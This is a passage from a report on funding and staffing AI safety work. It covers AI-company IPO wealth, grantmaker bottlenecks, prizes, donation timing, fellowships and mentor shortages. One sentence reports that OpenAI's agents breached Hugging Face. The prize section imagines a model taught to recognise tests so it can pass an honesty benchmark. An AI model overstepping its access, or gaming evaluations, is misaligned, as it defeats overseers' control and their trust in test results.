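Now that the field as a whole has money, funders tend to look for neglected areas within it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and setting a high bar for three. One of those three was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The topic is important because, according to the call, all current approaches may fail at that task, and new approaches are neglected by definition. Open Philanthropy still discouraged most applicants from choosing this area. It acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew.

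Neglectedness did influence the choice of techniques. In research on how models represent concepts internally, the call was for methods other than sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied tool.

Todd applied the same idea to countries. He suggested that donors outside the United States fund think tanks where they live, and mentioned opportunities in China open only to Chinese citizens. He also thought a large funder could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, so a small donor could support them first and pass them on to larger funders once they had shown promise. Manifund lists one fund that specialises in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals and new projects. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, partly to reach work its earlier rounds had not supported.

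Scores become easier to distort as funders narrow their search. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of rainforest protection, which gets little attention although climate change gets a great deal. But a neglected solution needs its own estimates of importance and tractability, and nobody can list every possible solution to compare it with. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one. Almost any project in AI safety will look neglected if its supporters define its topic narrowly enough.

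### Old counts and moving targets

Funding for AI safety has tripled in a year, so using a year-old funding total overstates neglectedness by about a point on the 80,000 Hours scale. The choice of what to include in the total matters as much. Coefficient's figures for 2024 are $46 million for technical safety alone and $168 million with security and fieldbuilding.

Funders also respond to one another, so today's budget can be a poor measure of the gap a grant will fill. Coefficient is spending faster partly because it expects others to give later, but it warns that the money it is counting on in global health depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) advises multimillion-dollar donors to build organisations that can absorb next year's money. That is sensible if the money comes, but otherwise the new organisations will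 have staff and no funder. 80,000 Hours has no general way to include future funding in its scores, though it suggests considering where resources are heading.

People can also adjust scores to fit a conclusion they already hold. Todd recalls that 80,000 Hours settled on AI in 2016, after a program mastered the board game Go sooner than expected, because AI seemed the most likely cause of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That was an argument about importance, and it may well have been right. But each row of the charity's importance table represents a tenfold difference, so someone convinced that AI comes first can offset a tenfold rise in funding by rating its importance one row higher. 80,000 Hours doesn't simply follow its scores, which sometimes differ between problems by a factor of 10,000, because it doubts that the real differences are that large. This protects it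 from errors in the model but leaves more room for prior conviction to influence its priorities.

A funder can guard against this by deciding in advance how much money would be enough. In the two-cause example, that amount was $800 million. In its September post, Coefficient gives no such figure for AI safety and says it will keep expanding for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing.

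## Turning money into grants

The companies that build AI may soon produce far more charitable money than the AI safety field has ever had. Most of it has no set purpose yet, and turning it into grants takes skilled people a lot of time.

### How much may arrive

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which would add $12 billion for each 1% of the company they collectively own.

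These sums change with the share price. Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (October 2026) put the fund at $100 billion, assuming Anthropic would reach a valuation of $2 trillion. The $25 billion difference is at least five times the total donors had given to AI safety by mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates at under $5 billion.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion. A listing at $2 trillion would quadruple the stake's value. Employees will give money too. Anthropic matched early hires' donations at three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares became $4 million for charity. The company says about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

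Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff, cited by 80,000 Hours, expects $37–100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation.

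The assets pledged so far, Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, come to about $205 billion. Spending $40 billion a year would use them up in about five years if share prices stayed flat. US private foundations have to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be only about $10 billion here, and Anthropic's fund won't have to follow that rule because it will be a limited liability company. The forecasts therefore depend on rising share prices, very large gifts from founders and staff, or donors who spend unusually fast.

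### How little of it is for AI safety

Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The only use it has named is helping with AI's effects on the labour market, an area to which it has already committed $200 million. It says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the work AI policy groups do. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier programme, Claude Corps, pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free use of Claude. Neither the labour-market work nor Claude Corps is AI safety funding in the sense used here.

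The amounts companies set aside for safety are much smaller. Manifund expected the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, some of it for subjects outside AI safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The grants are credits for the company's training service, so researchers can't use them to pay salaries.

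If AI safety received 5% of Berger's $40 billion, yearly giving to the field would roughly double from the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. If it received 25%, one year's giving would be at least twice the total donors had given by mid-2026. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the money will come because hundreds of people at the two companies care about the subject. But employees who care about AI safety may also care about malaria, and they can leave their money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account where donors get a tax deduction immediately and have no deadline for passing the money on.

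### From an idea to a payment

Grantmakers start by finding projects. They read recent research, go to conferences, and ask promising people what they would do with a million dollars. They also publish calls for proposals. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through a call named *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The first application was meant to take less than an hour, and the foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. A single call can bring in 500 proposals, according to 80,000 Hours.

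The grantmaker then has to judge the project and the people. For the lead scanner described earlier, Coefficient could multiply a few probabilities. That is rarely possible for AI safety grants, so grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, discussions with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They still use rough calculations for parts of the problem, such as the chance that a bill will pass Congress.

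Applicants have an incentive to overstate their record, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and independent experts. In an example 80,000 Hours blended from several real cases, an applicant's last project failed because they screamed at their staff, but they have since taken anger management training and get on well with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide how much weight to give the past behavior and how to monitor the new project. Other funders may also have rejected the proposal for good reasons that the applicant doesn't mention.

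Next, the grantmaker writes up the case for the grant for a senior colleague or the donor. They may recommend funding only part of the work, or holding back the second half of the money until the project reaches a milestone. Lawyers also have to check the recipient. Open Philanthropy paid grants under its 2025 call only after legal due diligence. It also warned applicants that it might stop accepting proposals if it lacked the staff to evaluate them.

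After the payment, the grantmaker checks in with the project anywhere from once a year to every other week, and eventually decides whether to renew the grant. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn struggling grantees, who were still shocked to lose their funding.

Few of these steps get faster when a funder has more money, because the work grows with the number of proposals and grants. Twenty grants of $500,000 need twenty sets of references, while one grant of $10 million needs one set, though a more careful one. Funders are also slow to delegate this work, because checking a grantmaker's judgement of a person means repeating much of the investigation, whereas a manager can simply read a researcher's paper before it goes out.

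Delay can also stop a project from starting. Coefficient once gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to found an organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower, because both researchers had other job offers.

### Thirty to sixty people

In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raised it to between 70 and 90. The table divides three levels of yearly giving by these staff estimates. One of the levels, $1.85 billion, is what the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

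| Grants per year | Per person, 30 grantmakers | Per person, 60 grantmakers | Per person, 90 grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $33 million | $17 million | $11 million |
| $1.85 billion | $62 million | $31 million | $21 million |
| $10 billion | $333 million | $167 million | $111 million |

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At that rate, the current grantmakers could give away $1 billion a year. Yet the former Coefficient grantmaker saw plausibly good proposals get rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them, and saw promising ideas that nobody pursued. At the current scale, then, hiring more staff might do more to improve the choice of grants than to increase the total. Muehlhauser puts more weight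 on the total, and says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, those millions usually sit in an account for another year. He was encouraging people to apply, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which quotes him.

The existing staff could not give away $10 billion a year by working as they do now. In 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators and made more than 200 grants worth $157 million. That is nearly 70 grants per investigator, at an average of a little under $800,000 each. Giving away $10 billion at that average would take more than 12,000 grants. Each of 60 grantmakers would have to approve more than 200 a year, nearly one every working day, and also read the proposals they turned down.

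Staff numbers have grown much more slowly than the money. Coefficient's programme staff grew by a factor of roughly 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. At that pace, it would take seven and a half to ten years to have ten times as many grantmakers.

### More grantmakers, or fewer decisions

80,000 Hours thinks the field will need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubles. A tenfold increase in giving would require 300 to 600 grantmakers, a quarter to a half of the whole field as McAleese counted it in 2025. Plenty of bright young people apply, but funders struggle to find experienced people who know AI safety and can manage a team. Such people are also scarce in research and policy. Grantmakers from other fields may be a better source, since they already know how to assess a proposal and would mainly need to learn the subject. If funders hire quickly, inexperienced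 people could each control tens of millions of dollars, and it may take years to find out which of them chose badly.

New donors don't all need their own staff. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy people should consider letting others direct much of their giving. Donors who did this could start giving sooner. But if they all chose the same few funders, the money would go to people already short of time, and those funders' blind spots would affect even more of the field.

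With larger and longer grants, grantmakers have fewer decisions to make. If the average grant rose to $8 million, $10 billion would take 1,250 grants, or about 21 for each of 60 grantmakers. A three-year grant also replaces three yearly decisions with one. Such grants also let established groups hire before they need the staff. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood relies largely on Coefficient's funding, as Stan recounts.

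But few applicants can make good use of $8 million, and most of those who can are already well known. Critics of current funding complain that it depends too heavily on personal networks in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and larger grants would probably make this worse. Larger grants also give the funder fewer chances to stop supporting a weak project. With a three-year grant, such a project can carry on for three years unless the payments depend on milestones.

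Under regranting, a donor gives budgets to individuals, who can each make grants without a committee. This suits small, fast grants. Manifund began its scheme in 2023 with about $2 million for six months. One of its regrantors paid for five weeks of a researcher's time so that he didn't have to look for a job. A year later, he founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare and has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund picked that example to promote the scheme, so it isn't good evidence about the typical regrant. Regranting is hard to scale. With budgets of $1 million each, giving away $1 billion would take 1,000 regrantors, nearly as many people as work in the field. Much larger budgets would need the same checks as any other grant, including on whether regrantors were funding their friends.

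### Paying for results

With a prize, the funder announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it. In 1996, the XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-seat craft to space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying, and one had won. People the funder has never heard of can compete, and nobody has to judge their character beforehand. But investors and sponsors paid the $100 million, and much of it went to teams that lost. A small AI safety group with no investors may be unable to fund years of work on the chance of winning a prize.

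A prize also needs a goal that judges can check. They can check whether a craft has reached space twice, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable AI system is safe. Teams would work towards whatever the judges measured, so if the prize were for a model that never lied in a set of test conversations, the winner might have taught its model to recognise tests. Even a well-defined goal can be too hard. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, for landing a private spacecraft on the moon, expired without a winner after the teams had invested more than $420 million.

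Bounties apply the same idea to smaller tasks. A funder could offer $50,000 to anyone who reproduces the main result of an important safety paper, or shows that it fails. Checking such work is relatively cheap, and a researcher without a famous employer has a fair chance of winning. But someone still has to choose which results are worth reproducing, and bounties don't help with research whose questions are still vague.

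Funders can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. This worked because the buyers could specify what a good vaccine must do and use clinical trials to check whether it did. AI safety donors could do something similar for secure computing clusters or tools for auditing models, since engineers can write specifications for those, but not for a solution to alignment.

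All these methods require the funder to choose a goal and write good rules instead of choosing people. A mistake in the rules affects every competitor. The exchange is worthwhile when the goal is easy to check, because one set of rules can replace hundreds of separate investigations.

### Commissioning projects

An ordinary grant application requires one person to notice a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it. Someone good at one of these may be poor at the others. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, separates these roles. It pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal, then looks for funders and someone to lead the work, so the author doesn't have to lead it.

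Grantmakers can also commission work from groups they already know. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start one for practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered this and went ahead because of his advice and a grant.

Commissioning can fill gaps that no applicant has noticed, but it takes even more staff time per grant than reading proposals. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for commissioning, which left unsolicited applicants with one fewer way to apply. Commissioning also depends more on the funder being right about what the field needs. Applicants tend to agree with the person who controls the money, and may treat a passing remark as a condition of the grant. A funder with a mistaken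 idea could therefore find several capable teams willing to carry it out.

### When to spend

Donors who hold AI shares also have to decide how quickly to give. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) collected comments from about five people with relevant knowledge on questions he had written for an October strategy summit. The first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves.

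An 80% fall would also hurt funders other than the new donors. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, are heavily exposed to AI too. These two funders and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the giving that Manifund expected in 2026, so a crash could hit most of the field's large funders in the same month.

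Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares and could give it now or in two years. A 10% chance that the shares fall by 80% reduces their expected value by $8 million. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that AI will by then have advanced so far that safety grants no longer help. If the two chances are independent, the expected amount that can still do good after two years is about $74 million, ignoring any growth in the shares. Most of the loss comes from the chance that the grants arrive too late, so someone who expects powerful AI soon has good reason to give now even if they don't fear a crash.

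The two chances are probably not independent, however. One of Chen's commenters suggested that funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because a crash would be a sign that AI was advancing more slowly. If so, AI shares are sensible for a safety donor to hold, because they are worth most when the danger is nearest. But a company can lose its value while the technology keeps advancing. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival, and price competition could also wipe out profits. Safety funders would then have less money while the danger was as great as before.

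A donor who fears this can sell shares now and keep the cash, so the fear is a better reason to sell early than to make grants in a hurry. Holding cash also lets the donor spend it on AI labour once AI systems are rapidly improving AI, an option MacAskill and Taylor discuss. If those systems could do good safety research cheaply, a dollar kept until then might buy far more research than a dollar spent on a human researcher's time today. A donor who waits is betting that somebody will still be able to act on the results, and that people will already have built ways to check the AI systems' work.

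Grantees have less choice, because a group that doubles its staff on a three-year promise still has to pay salaries if the funder's shares collapse in the second year. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the exchange's fortune, could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Funders who want organisations to grow now can reduce this danger by selling enough shares to cover the whole grant when they sign it.

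## Researchers and mentors as the limiting supply

A research group can't spend most of a grant until it finds people to hire. As with grantmakers, there are plenty of young applicants but few people experienced enough to supervise or manage them.

### Getting into a fellowship

Newcomers usually enter the field through a fellowship. The best documented is MATS, which matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks the summer 2026 applicants.

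| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' own selection | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test task or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did most of the early sorting, and mentors then chose from the remaining 804 people. MATS waitlisted 63 of the people the mentors ranked.

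Competition for places at MATS has become much tougher. Its co-director Ryan Kidd wrote in the discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications for the summer cohorts rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 1,454 in 2025 and 2,210 in 2026.

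Other programmes are harder still to get into. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed roughly three years of publications about hiring by people in the field and found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, reports a rate of about 3%. These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because the same person often applies to several programmes. An applicant with five independent 3% chances would have a 14% chance of at least one offer.

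Zurek also found that many fellowships leave places unfilled, which a shortage of money can't explain. Either too few good people apply or the programmes can't recognise them, and there is some evidence for the second. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave participants (MATS, 2026). A standard coding test helped to predict who got in, but not how well they did. Rejected applicants never received ratings, so nobody knows how they would have performed. Still, with selection this noisy, fellowships must be rejecting some people who would have done as well as those they accept.

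### From fellowship to job

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, more than the 1,100 or so whom McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025. At McAleese's growth rates, the field would add nearly 300 people over the following year. Even if a tenth of its staff also left and employers replaced them all, there would be only about 400 openings, or one for every five or six fellows. The real number of openings is probably higher, because McAleese counted people at organisations and probably missed researchers on personal grants.

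Programmes report much better results than this. By the MATS figure cited earlier, about 80% of its alumni work in the field. If 80% of all 2,000 fellows did, those 1,600 people would outnumber everyone in McAleese's count. Either that count is far too low, or MATS places its fellows much better than most programmes do, or "working in AI safety" includes more than having a job in the field.

The third explanation is at least partly right. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, which Richards summarised, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% through independent research. Only 46% of alumni responded, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could have been from 36% to 90%, depending on what the rest were doing.

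A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had the same weakness. MATS received 123 responses and warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Fellowships therefore seem to help people get hired partly by giving them credentials and references. If employers have a fixed number of posts, a better reference changes who gets a post without adding to the field.

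Results from other programmes are patchier. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on safety. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 11% went on to do another fellowship. He estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and by eye, and his data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. No one has worked out how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

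The route to a first job can also be long. About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay for a second phase of six months or more, Kidd said in a January 2026 interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). The median fellow is 27. He said the field was growing by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by 40 to 70%. If applications grew by 50% a year for three years, they would more than triple, while the field would roughly double.

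Kidd did not think a lack of money explained the gap. Hiring managers told him they had the funds and clearly needed staff, but applicants fell short of their bar. He said some teams were still growing very fast, with Anthropic's alignment science team tripling each year and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, doubling.

### Too few supervisors

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 to find out why the bar is so high. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organisations. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Even when there is money to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops.

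For example, a researcher who can spare 15 hours a week for supervision can take three juniors if each needs five hours. A fourth would leave all of them with too little help. So organisations look for people who need almost no supervision, which rules out most of those who have just finished a fellowship. Some AI companies get round the limit by hiring only people who can work with that little supervision. Kidd had heard of one manager at Anthropic with 18 direct reports.

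Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, employers rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they already trust. Several wanted more time to observe candidates, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether someone can do well without close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people.

AI tools may be raising the bar further. Senior engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, they will also stop training future supervisors.

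Teichman describes his findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations he interviewed, and it has an interest in the conclusion that the field needs better training. He spoke to employers but not to the candidates they had rejected. An employer may say that candidates aren't good enough when it could have trained them but preferred not to. Some large organisations also had room to grow, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring.

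There is much less evidence on governance. Teichman did fewer interviews there, and they suggested a different gap: many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, and most of that knowledge comes only from working in it. Zurek found almost no current public information on what policy organisations need. The claim that supervisors are the main constraint therefore applies to technical research, and nobody has good evidence on whether it holds for the rest of the field.

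### A toy model of the mentor pool

A simple model shows how fast the number of mentors could grow if they all came from the field's own trainees. Each mentor trains *s* people a year, a fraction *q* of them become mentors, and this takes *L* years. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors at time *t*, then

d*M*/d*t* = *s* · *q* · *M*(*t* − *L*),

because the people who become mentors today started training *L* years ago. If the pool grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*) when they started. This gives

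*g* = *s* · *q* · e^(−*gL*).

With *s* = 3, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 3, *g* is about 0.18 and the pool doubles in about four years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Growth rate *g* | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 3.9 |
| A fifth of trainees become mentors (*q* = 0.2) | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Each mentor trains 1.2 people a year | 0.09 | 7.6 |
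| Trainees become mentors in 18 months | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 0.11 | 6.1 |
| Outside recruits add 10% to the pool each year | 0.24 | 2.8 |

All three starting values are guesses, though there is some evidence for *s*. MATS has about 1.2 fellows per mentor in each cohort and began running three cohorts a year in 2026. A mentor who took part in all three would train three or four people a year, and one who took part once would train one or two. *MATS mentor selection*, by Filan, describes an earlier cohort in which the median fellow shared a mentor with just one other person. Nobody has published figures for *q* or *L*.

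Doubling *q* does more than halving *L*. A programme that trains half as many people but turns twice the share of them into mentors would produce as many mentors.

At three trainees per mentor, 2,000 fellows a year would need nearly 670 mentors. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff at all levels in 2025. Some mentors must therefore come from outside his count or take on more than three trainees, and many fellows probably get less supervision than those at MATS.

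### Whether money can buy mentors

MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, and Kidd says such applications are growing by about 50% a year. Perhaps most of the rejected applicants would have been poor supervisors. But if some were good, mentors were not the only constraint, because MATS must also have lacked places for their fellows. Donors can pay for more places.

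Money can also bring in senior people from elsewhere. In the January interview, Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer on a leading company's safety team earns around $350,000 a year, and that researchers at mid-level and above earn more than $1 million. He said FAR.AI paid research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though that may have risen since. A nonprofit that wants a senior researcher from a company has to close much of that gap or find someone willing to take a large pay cut. Paying 100 senior researchers $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, about 5% of what the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

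How much this helps depends on where the recruits worked before. A researcher who leaves Anthropic's safety team for a nonprofit may gain the freedom to publish and to work on problems that companies neglect. But the field has no more supervisors than before, and the juniors at Anthropic need a new supervisor. Hiring from a university department or a company's capabilities team does add a supervisor, though the newcomer may need months to learn the subject. The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes recruits can supervise from their first day.

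In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued for creating more senior posts. He had recently founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and acknowledged that this made him biased. He estimated that the field had twice as many capable people as places for them, counting those who could contribute within a month of being hired, or 20 times as many, counting those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method and relied on his impression of applicants whom Apollo and others had rejected.

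Hobbhahn responded to the claim that mentors were the bottleneck by pointing out that every senior researcher was once a junior. He thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, especially those who had managed staff in other fields. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues, plenty of computing power and little reason to train newcomers. New organisations would give people somewhere to learn to supervise. He suggested funding groups of up to five people for a year of research, with grants of $100,000 to $300,000 per person. If a group failed, its members would have learned something and could look for work at another one.

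His argument about the companies is weaker now that they train newcomers themselves. Anthropic has a programme, and OpenAI is running a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. His main point still holds, because other industries expect new staff to contribute little for their first few months and treat the cost as an investment. A safety group with a one-year grant can hardly do that, but one with a three-year grant can. Longer grants could therefore raise *q* without the field having to find more senior researchers.

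Hobbhahn also wanted the field to grow about tenfold every two years, which training alone almost certainly could not achieve. To grow that fast in the toy model with *L* = 3, each mentor would have to train about 36 future mentors a year. If trainees could become mentors after six months, two-thirds of them would have to do so. At the model's starting values, the pool takes 13 years to grow tenfold.

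Over a year or two, the supply of supervisors limits technical research regardless of budget, because higher salaries can't turn this year's fellows into experienced researchers by next summer. Over five years, that supply depends much more on money, provided the money funds training posts and recruits from outside the field. Hiring that only moves people between safety teams would not reduce the shortage.

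### Managers, generalists and founders

Many employers say that some other jobs are harder to fill than research jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field. For jobs outside technical research, several thought a short course or fellowship could be enough preparation for someone with one to three years of relevant experience. Teichman found a far higher bar for researchers, so the shortage outside technical research may be easier to fix.

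According to Zurek, some openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers and heads of operations who also know AI safety well. The people they find tend to be either junior staff committed to the cause or experienced managers with little interest in it. Most fellowships select for research skill, so good organisers have no obvious way into the field. Zurek's evidence includes five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff, and much of the rest is anecdotal.

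In 2023, by contrast, Hobbhahn reported finding plenty of good people who wanted to work in operations, which he had worried would hold Apollo back. But he was staffing a small new organisation, while the 2026 complaints come mostly from groups that need someone to run a much larger one.

Managers can increase the number of juniors each researcher takes on. MATS assigns research managers to help fellows with planning and progress, so mentors can concentrate on the research. If this let each mentor train 4.5 people a year instead of 3, the pool in the toy model would double in three years rather than four. Research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so employers could hire people who would never become mentors. But Kidd says organisations of 10 to 30 people usually want a good manager with research experience, and few candidates have both.

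Kidd makes a similar case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argues that researchers in the field get more status and often more pay, so people who could build organisations do research instead. He sees training programmes and founders as the main limits on growth. Kidd runs a training programme himself and describes the essay as a collection of "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like. One critic replied that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large existing organisation, which would absorb a great deal of talent. The critic also doubted that founders with no strategic understanding of AI would do much good.

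Zurek looked for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. She guessed that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that only some survive. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a start-up. That is a high rate for a research programme, but it doesn't show how many more good organisations other founders could have built.

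Part of the shortage comes from what employers require. Zurek wrote that there were almost no groups outside AI safety from which to recruit people with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no professional community. Another reader objected that the environmental movement has been building its field for more than a century, and that labour, health and religious movements employ thousands of people with the same skills. A recruiter could approach the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with a chapter in every state. Someone who had spent ten years building those chapters would still need to learn about AI, but that might take less time than teaching a young researcher to run an organisation.

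Training programmes have started to respond. For example, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. The track's first cohort was due to finish on December 4, so it is too early to know how many participants will start an organisation or find a job running one.

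## Whether rapid growth lowers quality

A field can grow faster than its supply of supervisors if it gives each newcomer less help. Some senior people in AI safety think this growth has already gone too far, and complain that the researchers with the best chance of progress on alignment are busy dealing with newcomers. Growth could lower the quality of research in at least four ways.

| Possible harm | What observers would see if it were happening |
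|---|---|
| Weaker entrants | Newcomers do worse than earlier cohorts on the same tasks, judged by the same mentors |
| Less supervision each | More juniors per experienced researcher, and more mistakes that a supervisor would have caught |
| Attention spread over too many papers | Less accurate reviews, and good new papers that few people read |
| Drift towards easy work | A rising share of work on topics that are easy to fund or publish, while researchers abandon questions they consider more important |

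Most of the evidence comes from much larger sciences.

### Newcomers and their supervisors

Growth forces a programme to accept weaker people only if places increase faster than good applicants. At MATS, applications have grown faster than the field, so the programme could expand and still become more selective. In the comments on his essay on founders, Ryan Kidd said that the programme's bar had risen with every cohort for four years. A critic replied that the median participant had obviously got worse, and that half of the participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd answered that he thought the second claim was false, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all kept rising, though he had no plots ready to show.

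Kidd and the critic were partly judging different skills. Kidd said the programme had moved from theory towards experiments, and the critic cared little about extra skill in machine learning. Coding scores are weak evidence of quality, since in MATS's own data they didn't predict how well participants did. Mentors' ratings would be better evidence if the same mentors had rated every cohort.

American biomedicine shows that a rapid rise in a science's funding can be followed by a decline. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the increase was 66%. Growth then nearly stopped, and by 2007 the budget had lost 10.9% of its real value.

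Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found little sign that doubling the NIH budget produced extra output. American labs published more biomedical papers every year, but the growth was steady, and biomedicine's share of US scientific articles did not rise with its share of the research budget. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published. But nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and counts of papers would miss any improvement in quality, as they acknowledge.

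The evidence that junior researchers got less supervision is mixed. One chart shows the number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) rising rapidly while the number of lead investigators barely changed. By another count, postdocs in biology grew by 18% and senior life-science faculty by 13%, so the number of postdocs per senior faculty member rose by only about 4%.

The damage to careers after 2003 is much clearer. Applications for the NIH's main type of grant rose by 18% in three years while awards fell by 19%. The success rate fell from 20.5% to 14.7% for first-time applicants and from 35.1% to 23.6% for experienced applicants.

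Young researchers can be stranded even if the budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen use the equation

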